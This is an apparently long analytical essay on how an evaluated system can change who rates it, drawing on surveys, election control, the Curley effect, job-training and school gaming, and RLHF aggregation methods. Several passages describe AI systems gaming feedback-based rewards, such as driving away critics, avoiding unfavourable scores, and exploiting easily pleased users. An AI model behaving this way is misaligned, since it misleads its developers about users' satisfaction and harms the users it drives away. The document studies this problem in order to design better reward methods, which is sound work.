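Surveyors prefer to prevent the problem by choosing people at random. If the news app picks 1,000 readers by lottery and all of them answer, whether a reader is heard doesn't depend on how pleased they are, so the covariance is zero apart from chance. Meng compares this to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred it well, a spoonful is enough, however large the pot.

People chosen at random can still decline to answer. Delphi–Facebook invited a random sample of Facebook's active users, and Household Pulse invited a random sample of households for which the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address. Both surveys' estimates were far off. Meng (2022), in *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, warns that non-response and the bias it causes are both increasing.

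Surveyors can follow up with people who didn't answer. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 chosen readers respond, with an average score of 1.0. The app picks 60 of the 600 silent readers at random, then phones them or pays them until they answer. If those 60 average 0, they stand in for all 600, and the estimate becomes 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Each follow-up answer is expensive, but these 60 correct an error that would remain even with thousands more answers from willing readers. If only half of the 60 answer, the estimate can still be biased, though less than before, because the other half may have different views.

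Weighting takes less work because it uses only the responses that have already arrived. Each respondent counts in inverse proportion to their chance of responding, so someone with a 2% chance counts for 50 people and someone with a 10% chance counts for 10. Surveyors don't know these chances, so they usually adjust the weights until the sample matches the population on known characteristics such as age, sex and education.

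Whether weighting works depends on why people stay silent. Suppose half of the news app's 10,000 readers are young and half are old. If 60% of the young readers and 40% of the old readers are pleased, true approval is 50%. If 10% of young readers and 2% of old readers respond, regardless of what they think of the app, raw approval is 57%. Giving each age group half of the total weight corrects this to 50%.

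Now suppose that pleased readers are also twice as likely to respond as displeased readers of the same age. Among the young the rates are 12% and 6%, and among the old 3% and 1.5%. Raw approval is then 72%, and weighting by age lowers it only to 66%. The remaining 16 points of error come from different response rates within each age group, which weighting by age can't correct. The app could remove this error by counting each displeased respondent twice, but it would need to know that displeased readers are half as likely to respond, and it can't learn that from the responses.

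The same limit appeared in Household Pulse, which weighted its responses by education, race, age and sex, among other things, and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May 2021. Bradley and colleagues suggest that politics and rural residence may explain part of the remaining error, since the survey weighted for neither. They also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave with only the age and gender variables that Delphi–Facebook used. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi–Facebook in the same period, so better recruitment mattered more than better weights.

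Weighting reduces the error only if it lowers the correlation enough to offset the effect of uneven weights. Meng's formula for a weighted average replaces the middle factor with √((1 − f + C²) / f), where C measures how much the weights vary relative to their average, so more uneven weights make this factor larger. Mistakes in estimating small chances of responding are especially harmful. If an app estimates that a reader has a 1% chance of responding when the true figure is 4%, it counts her as 100 people instead of 25.

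Pollsters can also weight responses to match a known figure. From June 2021, one US panel weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that their estimated vaccination rate matched the CDC's. This may improve the panel's other estimates, but a developer rarely has an official count of satisfied users to match.

### When the system causes the response pattern

These examples measure how far uneven response can move an average, not how often AI systems exploit it. Surveyors usually don't cause the response patterns they face. Trump's supporters were less willing to answer polls, but not because pollsters gained from their silence. An AI system trained on the respondents' average can affect who responds. Training rewards it if the covariance rises and the benefit falls within the period that training takes into account. Review gating is a closer comparison than polling, because the business that benefits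 from the pattern also creates it.

This makes the surveyors' adjustments less dependable, because a correction estimated from last year's non-respondents may be wrong once a new version has changed who stays silent. Weighting can remove the reward for changing the mix of groups it accounts for, but not the reward for changing who responds within each group. In the example with young and old readers, suppose a new version of the app halves the response rates of displeased readers in both age groups. Weighted approval rises from 66% to 79%, even though nobody is happier and each age group still counts for half. A random panel chosen in advance offers more protection, as long as the system can't influence which panel members answer.

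## What happens when those being judged can choose their judges?

Voters judge mayors, governments judge job-training agencies by how many trainees find work, and states judge schools by their pupils' test scores. Mayors, agencies and schools can all influence whose votes or results count. Economists have studied how they do so, and voting theorists have worked out how hard it is to change an election's outcome by changing who takes part.

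### Adding and deleting voters

In 1992, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick defined several ways to control an election, including adding and deleting voters. The person running the election, called the chair, wants a particular candidate to win outright. In control by adding voters, the chair may bring in up to k people who hadn't planned to vote. In control by deleting voters, the chair may remove up to k people who had. *Sincere-Strategy Preference-Based Approval Voting Fully Resists Constructive Control* (Erdélyi, Nowak and Rothe, 2008) compares adding voters to get-out-the-vote drives and deleting them to voter suppression. Deletion can also mean persuading people to abstain, an example given in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025).

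Suppose 14 readers of the news app vote on which topic should lead its front page. Local news gets 5 votes, politics gets 5 and football gets 4, but the app's owner wants football to win. The owner could add two football fans, which would give football 6 votes. To win by removing voters instead, the owner would have to remove four, two from each rival topic, to bring both down to 3.

This is plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins. The owner adds only football fans, or removes each rival's supporters until it is one vote behind football, and counts how many people that takes. This calculation would be just as easy with a million voters.

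Approval voting lets each person approve of several options, and the option with the most approvals wins. It is harder to control because a newcomer who approves of football may also approve of its rivals. Suppose football, local news, politics and crime have 5 approvals each. A newcomer who approves of football and local news puts both ahead of politics and crime but leaves them tied, so the owner also needs someone who approves of football but not local news. With many options and many possible newcomers, finding the smallest group that works is NP-hard, which means that every known method can take impractically long on some large cases.

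Condorcet voting elects the option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes, if there is one. The table covers control by adding or deleting voters under all three rules.

| Rule | Making an option win | Stopping an option from winning |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Approval | Hard to do with the fewest voters, but easy to approximate | Easy |
| Condorcet | Hard, even approximately | Easy |

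In *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2025) prove that, for approval voting, a fast method can always find a group that exceeds the smallest possible size by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. They argue that NP-hardness therefore does not guarantee protection, since a chair may accept a solution slightly larger than necessary.

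NP-hardness is even weaker protection against an AI system that learns from feedback. It describes the worst cases, and many ordinary cases may be easy. A learning system also doesn't have to solve the problem in advance, because it can try small changes and keep the ones that raise its score. The rules that developers commonly use to combine scores are also easy to manipulate. For example, to raise an average as much as possible by removing ten people, a system would remove the ten who gave the lowest scores.

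Another obstacle is that real systems often can't add people individually. *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Bulteau, Chen and colleagues, 2014) studies an election chair who adds voters in bundles, as when a television advertisement also motivates some opponents or a voter brings her friends. Controlling a plurality election is computationally easy when the chair adds one voter at a time, but it becomes NP-hard when each choice can bring in three people. A news app's front page also brings people in bundles, since a story that attracts football fans may attract some people who dislike the app.

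The other obstacle is that a real chair doesn't know how everyone will vote, as the standard model assumes it does. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe (2008) explain in *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* that this assumption is cautious when proving that control is hard, because a problem that is hard for an all-knowing chair is hard for any chair. But it makes the results showing that control is easy less worrying, because a real chair has to guess. An app with detailed logs may be able to guess well about its current users, though not about people who have never used it.

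### When groups agree and when voting backfires

Voting theorists also ask how a rule should behave when the electorate changes. A rule is consistent if two groups that separately choose the same option also choose it when they vote together. Choosing the option with the higher median rating fails this test. Suppose three readers in each of two towns rate two versions of the news app from one to five stars.

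| | First town | Second town | Both towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1, 2, 2 (median 2) | 2, 5, 5 (median 5) | Median 2 |
| Version B | 1, 1, 3 (median 1) | 3, 4, 4 (median 4) | Median 3 |

Version A wins in each town, but version B wins when the app combines their ratings.

If every group of readers prefers one version, that version gets the higher average when the same people rate both, but it can get the lower average when different people rate each. Suppose new readers give version A an average of 2.2 and version B 2.0, while regular readers give them 4.2 and 4.0. Both groups prefer A, but if 90 new readers and 10 regulars rate A, it averages 2.4, and if 10 new readers and 90 regulars rate B, it averages 3.8. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A system that can influence who rates it could therefore get a higher average while serving every type of reader worse.

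A rule satisfies participation if voting honestly never gives a person a worse result than not voting. Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose the news app chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the topic with the most first choices. Nine readers rank three topics as follows.

| Readers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Football | Local news | Politics |
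| 2 | Football | Politics | Local news |
| 3 | Local news | Politics | Football |
| 2 | Politics | Local news | Football |

Local news wins because it beats both football and politics by 5 votes to 4. Then a tenth reader votes, ranking politics first, local news second and football last. Local news and politics now tie at 5 votes each, so there is no longer a Condorcet winner. Football wins instead because it has the most first choices, with 4. Her honest vote has changed the winner from her second choice to her last.

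The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and enough voters, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one sometimes gives a person a worse result for voting than for abstaining. Moulin's proof needed 25 voters, and Brandt, Geist and Peters later used a computer search to lower the number to 12, which is the smallest possible. With three options, some Condorcet rules avoid the problem.

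If developers used such a rule to choose between versions of a system, some people could get a version they prefer by not giving feedback. Few users would know enough about other people's ratings to tell when this would work, so the main harm might be that honest feedback sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. Choosing the version with the highest average rating avoids this problem when everyone rates the same fixed set of versions, because a user who scores A above B can never cause B to beat A.

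But that guarantee doesn't cover a system that can drive people away. The news app's least satisfied reader would rate it −2. An honest rating from her lowers the app's average, and the app can undo this by making her leave. If she never rates the app, it gains nothing by losing her. So if she wants to keep using it, she might be better off staying silent, even though averaging satisfies participation in the theorists' sense.

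### The mayor who wanted his opponents to leave

James Michael Curley was elected mayor of Boston four times between 1913 and the 1940s, with strong support from poor Irish voters. Early in the First World War, a British officer asked him for permission to recruit Bostonians, and Curley replied, "Take every damn one of them." Glaeser and Shleifer (2005) tell this story in *The Curley Effect* to illustrate his hostility to the city's richer residents of English descent. They argue that he encouraged these opponents to move out through insulting rhetoric and wasteful spending on his supporters.

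This could work because the mayor's share of the vote can rise even as he loses votes and becomes less popular with both groups. Suppose a city has 100 Irish and 100 English voters, and the mayor has the support of 80% of the Irish and 20% of the English, which gives him 50% of the vote. If 40 English voters leave and his support within each group stays the same, he gets 92 votes out of 160, or 57.5%. Even if the city's decline cuts his support to 75% of the Irish and 10% of the remaining English, he gets 81 votes out of 160, or 50.6%.

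In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the mayor belongs to one of two groups. He can tax each member of the other group and give the money to his own, but some of it is wasted. Voters prefer a mayor from their own group, but their votes also depend on what his policies have given or cost them and on their individual tastes. People move away if they can do better elsewhere. The mayor wants the largest possible share of the vote and doesn't care how rich the city is.

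In a simple version of the model, introducing a small tax raises his expected share if

v × (−r′) / (r(1 + r)) > w × (1 − s) / (2(1 − c)).

Here r is the number of voters in the other group for each voter in the mayor's own group, and r′ is how fast r changes as the tax rises, which is negative because the tax drives people out. The strength of group loyalty is v, and w measures how strongly people's votes respond to gains and losses from the mayor's policies. The favoured group receives a share s of the money, and c is the chance that the challenger comes from the mayor's own group.

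If nobody moved, r′ would be zero, and the tax would always lose him votes. Suppose the groups are equal in size, 80% of the money gets through, the challenger is equally likely to come from either group, and v and w are both 1. The tax then wins him votes if r falls by more than 0.4 for each unit of tax. As c approaches 1, the right-hand side grows without limit, because group loyalty doesn't help him against a challenger from the same group.

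In this model, residents' freedom to leave and a leader's foresight can both make policy worse, although economists often expect them to limit bad policy. The easier it is for opponents to leave, the more the mayor gains by driving them out, but he has to stay in politics long enough to benefit. A learner's horizon matters for the same reason, because the benefit of changing who gives feedback comes later.

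The policy can even hurt the favoured group. If the two groups' work is complementary, Irish wages fall when the English leave, and the Irish can lose more in wages than they receive from the mayor. But in the model, voters reward the mayor for the money he gives them and don't blame him for lower wages, so the strategy may be riskier for him than it looks.

### How strong is the evidence for the Curley effect?

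Boston's history partly fits this account. Curley built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish neighbourhoods while the streets of wealthy Beacon Hill decayed. Between 1910 and 1950, the city's population grew by 19.5%, the slowest growth of any US city that had more than 300,000 people in 1910. Over the same period, the population of Massachusetts grew by 39.3% and that of the country by 63.9%.

However, streetcars and automobiles were drawing people to the suburbs anyway, and Boston was small enough to leave easily. Curley also lost the mayoral elections of 1937, 1941, 1949 and 1951, despite the change in the electorate. These losses are compatible with the model if his later rivals also appealed to Irish voters, but they are poor evidence that driving out opponents kept him in office.

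Glaeser and Shleifer also discuss Coleman Young, who became Detroit's first Black mayor after winning the 1973 election by four percentage points. More than 90% of Black voters supported him, and more than 90% of white voters supported his opponent. Between 1970 and 1990, the Black share of Detroit's population rose from 43.7% to 75.7%. In 1981, Young beat his last white opponent by 32 points. Over roughly the same period, the city lost nearly a third of its population and its unemployment rate doubled to 20.6%.

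They acknowledge that they can't be sure Young intended to drive white residents out. He always said he supported integration, and much of the evidence about his motives comes from critics. The decline of the car industry, the growth of the suburbs and white hostility to a Black mayor could also explain much of the change.

The intention is clearer in Zimbabwe, where President Robert Mugabe openly told white opponents to leave. After he lost a constitutional referendum in 2000, his party supported invaders who seized 1,500 white-owned farms, and thousands of white people fled. But this case involved violence and intimidation, not just taxation. The main opposition party also had Black leaders and wide support among trade unions and students, so removing white voters could have been only part of how Mugabe kept power.

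Glaeser and Shleifer also ask why some mayors didn't follow Curley's example, and offer explanations they call conjectural. New York covered 303 square miles to Boston's 48, so moving outside the city and commuting was harder. Harold Washington, Chicago's first Black mayor, was 60 when he won the election and had less time to benefit from a changed electorate. The paper offers a coherent mechanism and several suggestive historical examples, but doesn't compare a large sample of cities or estimate how many votes any leader gained.

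### Counting trainees on the right day

The evidence is better for US job-training centres, whose records show when they counted each trainee. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 set up more than 620 of these centres and rewarded those that met performance targets. The main measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre formally closed their case.

The centres could choose that day within limits. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that under an earlier programme, some people stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with it. The government therefore required centres to close a case within 90 days of a trainee's last service. The centres then closed the cases of employed trainees immediately and waited up to 90 days for the others to find work.

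Training centres raised their measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% by choosing when to count trainees, according to Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) in *The Performance of Performance Standards*. They would have reported the lower figure if they had counted everyone on the day training ended. Both figures cover the same trainees, so this is selective elicitation, as when a chatbot asks for feedback at a favourable moment.

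Near the end of the financial year, centres could also choose whether to close a case now or leave it for the next year. Suppose a centre has a target of 64%, has closed 100 cases with 65 people employed, and has 10 unemployed trainees still waiting. Closing one more case leaves the rate at 64.4%, but closing two lowers it to 63.7%, so the centre closes one and saves nine for next year. A centre at 75% can close all ten and still meet the target. A centre at 55% has already missed the target, so it also closes all ten to keep them from lowering next year's rate. In the records, centres did close cases sooner when they were far above or far below their targets.

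Good performance alone would not explain why the timing depended on the target. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) also found that training raised people's earnings less at the centres that timed their reports most. Centres were also more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of the financial year. Badly run centres might time their reports more, so timing may not have caused all of the difference in earnings, but the findings suggest that it did trainees some harm.

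In 1990 the government began to measure employment three months after cases closed. Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres and found that nine of the eleven administrators who answered the question monitored former trainees until the measurement date. One centre called them in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Some centres paid for childcare or transport, or urged employers to keep the trainees on. This may have helped the trainees, but the administrators said they stopped offering placement or counselling after the third month.

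Courty and Marschke suggest measuring employment on a random day within a long window, so that centres have to help people throughout it. Developers could similarly ask for ratings at random moments. This would make it harder for a system to prepare for the question, but wouldn't stop it from driving away people who might give it low ratings.

Centres could also influence who enrolled. They earned credit when trainees found jobs, whether or not the training had helped, so they had a reason to choose people who would have found jobs anyway. Heckman and colleagues report evidence of this "cream skimming", but they also find that eligibility rules and people's own decisions affected who took part. Preferring applicants who are ready to work isn't necessarily harmful, because those applicants might also benefit most from training.

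### Keeping low scorers away from the test

Schools can raise their average test score by changing which students take the test. The University of Florida's *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006) describes economist David Figlio's study of whether Florida schools did this through suspensions. Figlio examined 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. In each incident, the school suspended two students, so he could compare punishments for the same event.

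Low-achieving students received longer suspensions throughout the year, which could reflect their past behaviour or teachers' prejudices. But Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that the gap grew during the testing period, and only in grades whose results had high stakes for the school. This is better evidence of gaming, because a general tendency to punish weaker students wouldn't produce that pattern.

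The effect was probably small. Low-achieving students received suspensions averaging 2.35 days, compared with 1.91 for higher achievers. Education Week quotes another education researcher, Jay Greene, calling the study valid but the effects relatively minimal.

Florida's education department replied that the incentive had disappeared in 2002, when the state began to reward improvement instead of overall performance. But schools may still gain by excluding students, depending on how the state measures improvement. If it averages each student's progress, a school gains by excluding the students likely to progress least. If it compares this year's school average with last year's, excluding low scorers still helps this year, although it makes improvement harder to show next year.

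Besides suspending students, schools can change who takes a particular test by placing more students in special education or making more of them repeat a year. Heckman and colleagues describe a study of Chicago, where schools did both after the city introduced test-based accountability in 1996–97, and maths and reading scores rose sharply. In another study they summarise, publishing report cards on hospitals led providers to avoid sicker people, so the hospitals' patients were less ill than before.

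### What carries over to AI systems

An average rating, like a share of the vote or an employment rate, can rise when the people who would lower it are no longer counted. The evidence from humans is strongest where the reward comes quickly and the action is simple, such as waiting a few weeks to close a case, and weakest for the Curley effect, which takes years. The evidence from AI systems is similar. Composer learned to avoid unfavourable scores when feedback usually arrived within an hour, but nobody has shown a deployed assistant learning to drive out critics over months.

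An AI system could drive away its opponents more easily than a mayor could. Curley's speeches reached both supporters and opponents, but a recommender can show each person something different, so it can repel one user without annoying the others. Leaving an app is also much easier than leaving a city, and in Glaeser and Shleifer's model, easier exit makes pushing people out more rewarding. But companies usually lose money when users leave. A developer who watches revenue may stop a system from shrinking its audience, just as a mayor who cares about the city's wealth has less reason to drive out rich residents.

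Officials and teachers can work out how a rule operates and decide to exploit it. An AI system can come to exploit a rule without understanding it, because training can reinforce whatever happened to raise its score. It is therefore less reassuring to learn that an AI system had no plan to exploit a rule than to learn the same about a mayor. But AI systems are easier to study. Nobody can rerun Boston's history with a mayor who gained nothing from emigration, but developers can retrain a system with a different reward and see whether it still loses the same users.

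AI developers can also correct a bad rule faster. The US government took from 1982 to 1990 to replace the measure that job-training centres were gaming, while Cursor's developers can release a new version of Tab within hours. But the same speed also lets a system find new ways to exploit the replacement.

Elections and schools have legal and record-keeping protections that user feedback often lacks. Electoral rolls list who may vote, and schools know which students should have taken a test, so an outsider can count who is missing. A chatbot's ratings have no such list unless its developers keep one, and someone who stopped using the chatbot after a bad experience may disappear from the data.

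## Which ways of learning a reward from many users weaken the incentive?

When developers fit a reward model to many people's judgements, the way they combine those judgements affects how much a system trained on it could gain from a different pool of people. The system gains if the developers refit the reward model to a new pool that likes what the system already does more than the old pool did.

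Suppose the news app usually leads with sport. It could recruit a new kind of fan, drive off critics, add more users of a type it already has, or change the mix of types while the number of users stays the same. Researchers designed most of the methods below to treat minorities fairly or to discourage people from lying about their preferences, not to deal with a system that changes its pool of users, so the verdicts on these four moves are inferences from how each method works.

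### Pooling everyone's comparisons

The standard method fits one Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from the gap between two outputs' rewards, to everyone's comparisons. With only two outputs, if people choose A over B in a share p of all comparisons, then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 40 football fans and 60 local readers each compare a sports page with a local page ten times. Football fans choose the sports page 90% of the time and local readers 20%. The pooled share is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%, so the sports page's reward is 0.08 lower than the local page's. Any of these changes would raise the share to 55% and put the sports page 0.20 ahead:

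- recruiting 20 rugby fans who choose as the football fans do
- driving off 20 local readers
- adding 20 more football fans
- replacing 10 local readers with football fans.

The app could get the same result with the same users by having each football fan make 15 comparisons instead of ten. Doubling both groups would have no effect, so pooling creates an incentive to seek a favourable mix of users rather than a larger number of them.

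Small changes in reward can have large effects on behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, gives the standard formula for a fully trained model. The probability of each output is proportional to its probability before training times exp(βr), where r is the output's reward and a larger β means that training pushes harder towards high rewards. If β is 10 and the app was equally likely to produce either page before training, the chance of a sports page is 31% under the first reward and 88% under the second.

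In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how a group's share affects what a pooled reward model learns. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences, varied the ratio between the groups, and tested how often the reward model predicted each group's choices.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
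| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy came at the first step, when the majority came to outnumber the minority by two to one. At that ratio, the model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. If real users behave similarly, a system could make the reward model ignore a group without driving most of its members away.

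With more than two outputs, a Bradley–Terry model that can give each output any reward ranks them by their Borda score. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this is the chance that a random person prefers the output to a random alternative. Suppose 51% of readers rank sport first, a mixed page second and local news third, while the other 49% rank the mixed page first, local news second and sport third. Sport wins both of its head-to-head votes with 51%, so it scores 0.51. The mixed page narrowly loses to sport, but everyone prefers it to local news, so it scores 0.745 and comes first. Sport would overtake it only if the first group grew to more than two thirds of readers, so in this case the system would have to change the pool of readers a lot before it gained from doing so.

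### Rankings that nobody supports

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, judges rules by conditions called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward learning. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to match the majority's preference on every pair if it can produce a ranking that does so. They proved that when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an output's features, the Bradley–Terry method and a broad class of similar methods can fail both axioms.

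*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how the first failure can happen with only one person. To adapt the paper's example, suppose a reader values each extra unit of football at 0.5 and each extra unit of local news at 1. Page A has one more unit of football than the standard page. Page C has 0.1 units less football and 0.1 units more local news. She therefore values A at 0.5, C at 0.05 and the standard page at 0.

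If the two weights are fitted to her three choices, with their size limited so that their squares add up to 1, the best fit gives football a weight of almost 1 and local news about 0.06. Page C then scores about −0.09 and ranks below the standard page, although the only reader prefers page C. The fit favours football because page A differs from the other two pages much more than they differ from each other. Developers may not set such a limit, but Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement between people has a similar effect, because large weights fit badly when people make opposite choices.

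So even with one reader, the ranking depends on which comparisons the app asks for. If it asked her to compare C with the standard page eight times as often as the other pairs, the fit would rank them correctly.

Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that more flexible rewards don't remove the problem. Pareto optimality and majority consistency can both fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and Pareto optimality can fail when it is a simple neural network of any fixed width above one. In an idealised setting, they restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards by spreading the comparisons evenly over all the ways outputs can differ, but majority consistency can still fail.

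Ge and colleagues changed the rule instead of the data. Their rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the output that wins the most head-to-head majority votes among those a linear reward can place there without overruling a unanimous preference. This satisfies both axioms if each person's ranking fits a linear reward.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that condition. They allow each output a correction to its linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. Only the linear part can score new outputs, so they also penalise the mistakes that part makes without the correction. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, their linear reward violated the axioms 16.12% less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

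These methods represent the current pool more faithfully, but they don't protect against changes to it. If one of two types of reader grows from 49% to 51% of the pool, majority consistency reverses every ranking on which the two types disagree. Pareto optimality can also reward a system for driving away the last dissenter, because the remaining readers are then unanimous.

### Serving the worst-off group

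Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF to stop the majority from dominating. The method sorts people into a fixed number of groups. It alternates between fitting a reward model to each group and moving each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices. It then trains the main model in steps, each time improving results for the group with the lowest reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Pooled training produced positive but wordy text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and concise.

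*MaxMin-RLHF* also tested a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 questions, using GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. On one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. Pooled training on a ten-to-one mix won 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. This comparison favours MaxMin-RLHF because, according to the paper, the users in its training data were evenly split. Compared with pooled training on an even split, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage ranged from 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points across six groups. These gains are uncertain because, with 50 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. *MPO* (2025) describes this kind of training as unstable and expensive.

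If the developers know who belongs to which group, the size of a group doesn't affect the minimum reward across groups. The system then gains nothing by duplicating a type of user or changing the mix of users, and recruiting a new group can't raise the minimum. But the system gains a lot if the worst-off group disappears, as can happen under distributionally robust optimisation. It can also gain if only a group's harshest members leave, because the developers then fit that group's reward to the people who remain.

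Duplication can matter when an algorithm has to find the groups. Suppose equal numbers of two kinds of football reader want positions 0 and 1 on a scale, a few local readers want 4, and the algorithm sorts everyone into two groups to minimize the total squared distance within groups. At first, the local readers get their own group. But once each kind of football reader outnumbers them by more than 17 to 1, the total is smaller if the two kinds are separated and the local readers are grouped with one of them. The local readers are still in the pool, but no reward model represents them. MaxMin-RLHF sorts people by how well each model predicts their choices instead of by distance, but it also uses a fixed number of groups.

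### A separate reward for each person

Developers can also learn a separate reward for each person. Most people make too few comparisons to learn a reward from those alone, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that build each person's reward from a few shared components and estimate only how much weight each component gets for that person.

If the news app chooses each reader's page using only her own reward, a rise in the number of football fans doesn't by itself put more football on her page. None of the other methods protects an individual reader as strongly, but the protection is incomplete. The app learns the shared components from the whole pool of readers, so if most readers of one type have left, there may no longer be a component that fits those who remain.

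Developers usually still need one number to train the system or to choose between versions. If they average the personal rewards, the system again gains when anyone with a below-average reward leaves. Personal rewards may also make it easier for the system to exploit people who are easy to please, as a simulated therapy chatbot did in a study by Williams and colleagues.

A preliminary test of group-level rewards found little improvement. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, trained reward models on comparisons of Reddit summaries by 21 workers. One pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time. When they split the workers into two groups and trained a model for each, accuracy was 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are close to guessing. The paper doesn't report the pooled model's accuracy for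 each group, so one group may have been easier to predict.

### Rules that discourage lying

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximises total welfare is strategyproof.

Their example of the second failure has two people and two outputs. Output A has 0.5 of each of two features, and B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. Ann cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second. If both are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so A wins and Ann gets 0.5. If Ann pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins and Ann gets 0.75.

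Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each person's feature weights separately, taking the median of each weight, and training the system against a cautious estimate that allows for errors in the data. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and the available behaviours, people gain little by lying, and the total benefit approaches the best possible as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. Without such assumptions, no strategyproof method (one where nobody gains by lying) can guarantee more than 1/k of the best total for k people. These results come from proofs rather than tests on real annotators.

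Using the median limits how much one person can gain by exaggerating, but a small change in the pool of users can still reverse the result. Suppose 51 readers give local news a weight of +1 and 49 give it −1. The average is 0.02 and the median is +1. If three of the 51 leave, the average falls only to −0.01, but the median drops to −1. A system can therefore gain a lot from a small change in the pool when the sides are close, but nothing when one side is far ahead.

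The median may not encourage honesty if people want influence for its own sake. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) model people who each want the developers to select their report as often as possible. Under a median rule, these people all end up reporting the same number, whatever they believe, because that gives each an equal chance of being the median.

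*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies two other strategyproof rules. One holds a separate vote on each question the system will face and ignores how strongly people feel. The other picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences. If 40 of 100 readers are football fans, the random rule follows a football fan 40% of the time, and each percentage-point increase in the share of fans raises that chance by one percentage point. The random rule has no threshold at which a small change in the mix of readers has a large effect, but every change has some effect.

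They also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much worse off any person can be than under a random choice between the options. But if a reader leaves and the developers remove her limit, the system can make choices that the limit ruled out. The limit can therefore add to the system's incentive to drive her away.

### Near-duplicates

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which can distort a pooled reward model by changing what each answer competes against. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. The method spreads hypothetical points evenly over the space of possible answers and assigns each point to the nearest actual answer. An answer's weight is the share of points it gets. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers at 0.2 and 0.8 get half of the weight each. If a near-copy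 of the first appears at 0.21, the two copies together get 50.5%, so the copy adds almost no weight.

The duplicates in this work are answers, not people, but a developer could weight evaluators in the same way. Suppose 50 local readers have tastes at 0.2 and 50 football fans have tastes at 0.8. Each group gets half the weight. Adding 50 more football fans at 0.8 doesn't change this, and neither does losing 49 of the local readers, because the last one keeps the whole group's weight.

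However, this rule gives a lot of influence to anyone with unusual tastes. One newcomer at 0.55, who slightly prefers sport, would get 30% of the weight and raise the total weight of people who prefer sport from 50% to 62.5%. If everyone counted equally, the app would need 34 recruits for the same shift. A system that could find people in sparsely populated parts of the scale would therefore gain more from recruiting them under this rule than under simple pooling. The rule also needs a measure of how similar two people are, and a poor measure could treat a real minority as near-copies of the majority.

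Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, addresses a related problem by looking for notes that people with different views find helpful. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that Community Notes predicts each rating from the rater's overall generosity, the note's quality, and how well the note matches the rater's ideology. It selects notes by their estimated quality alone, so support from one side isn't enough.

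Averaging the approval rates of two sides would similarly stop the news app from gaining by adding fans to one side. But the app could still gain by losing critics on the other side, as it could when survey responses are weighted by group.

### Rules proportional to population shares

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes that a group's influence should match its share of the population. If a group makes up a share w of the population, the system must choose that group's favourite output with probability at least αw, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 1 and football fans make up 40% of the population, the app would lead with football at least 40% of the time. A second condition limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In its strictest form, this condition prevents a group from lying to raise the probability of its favourite output above the group's true share.

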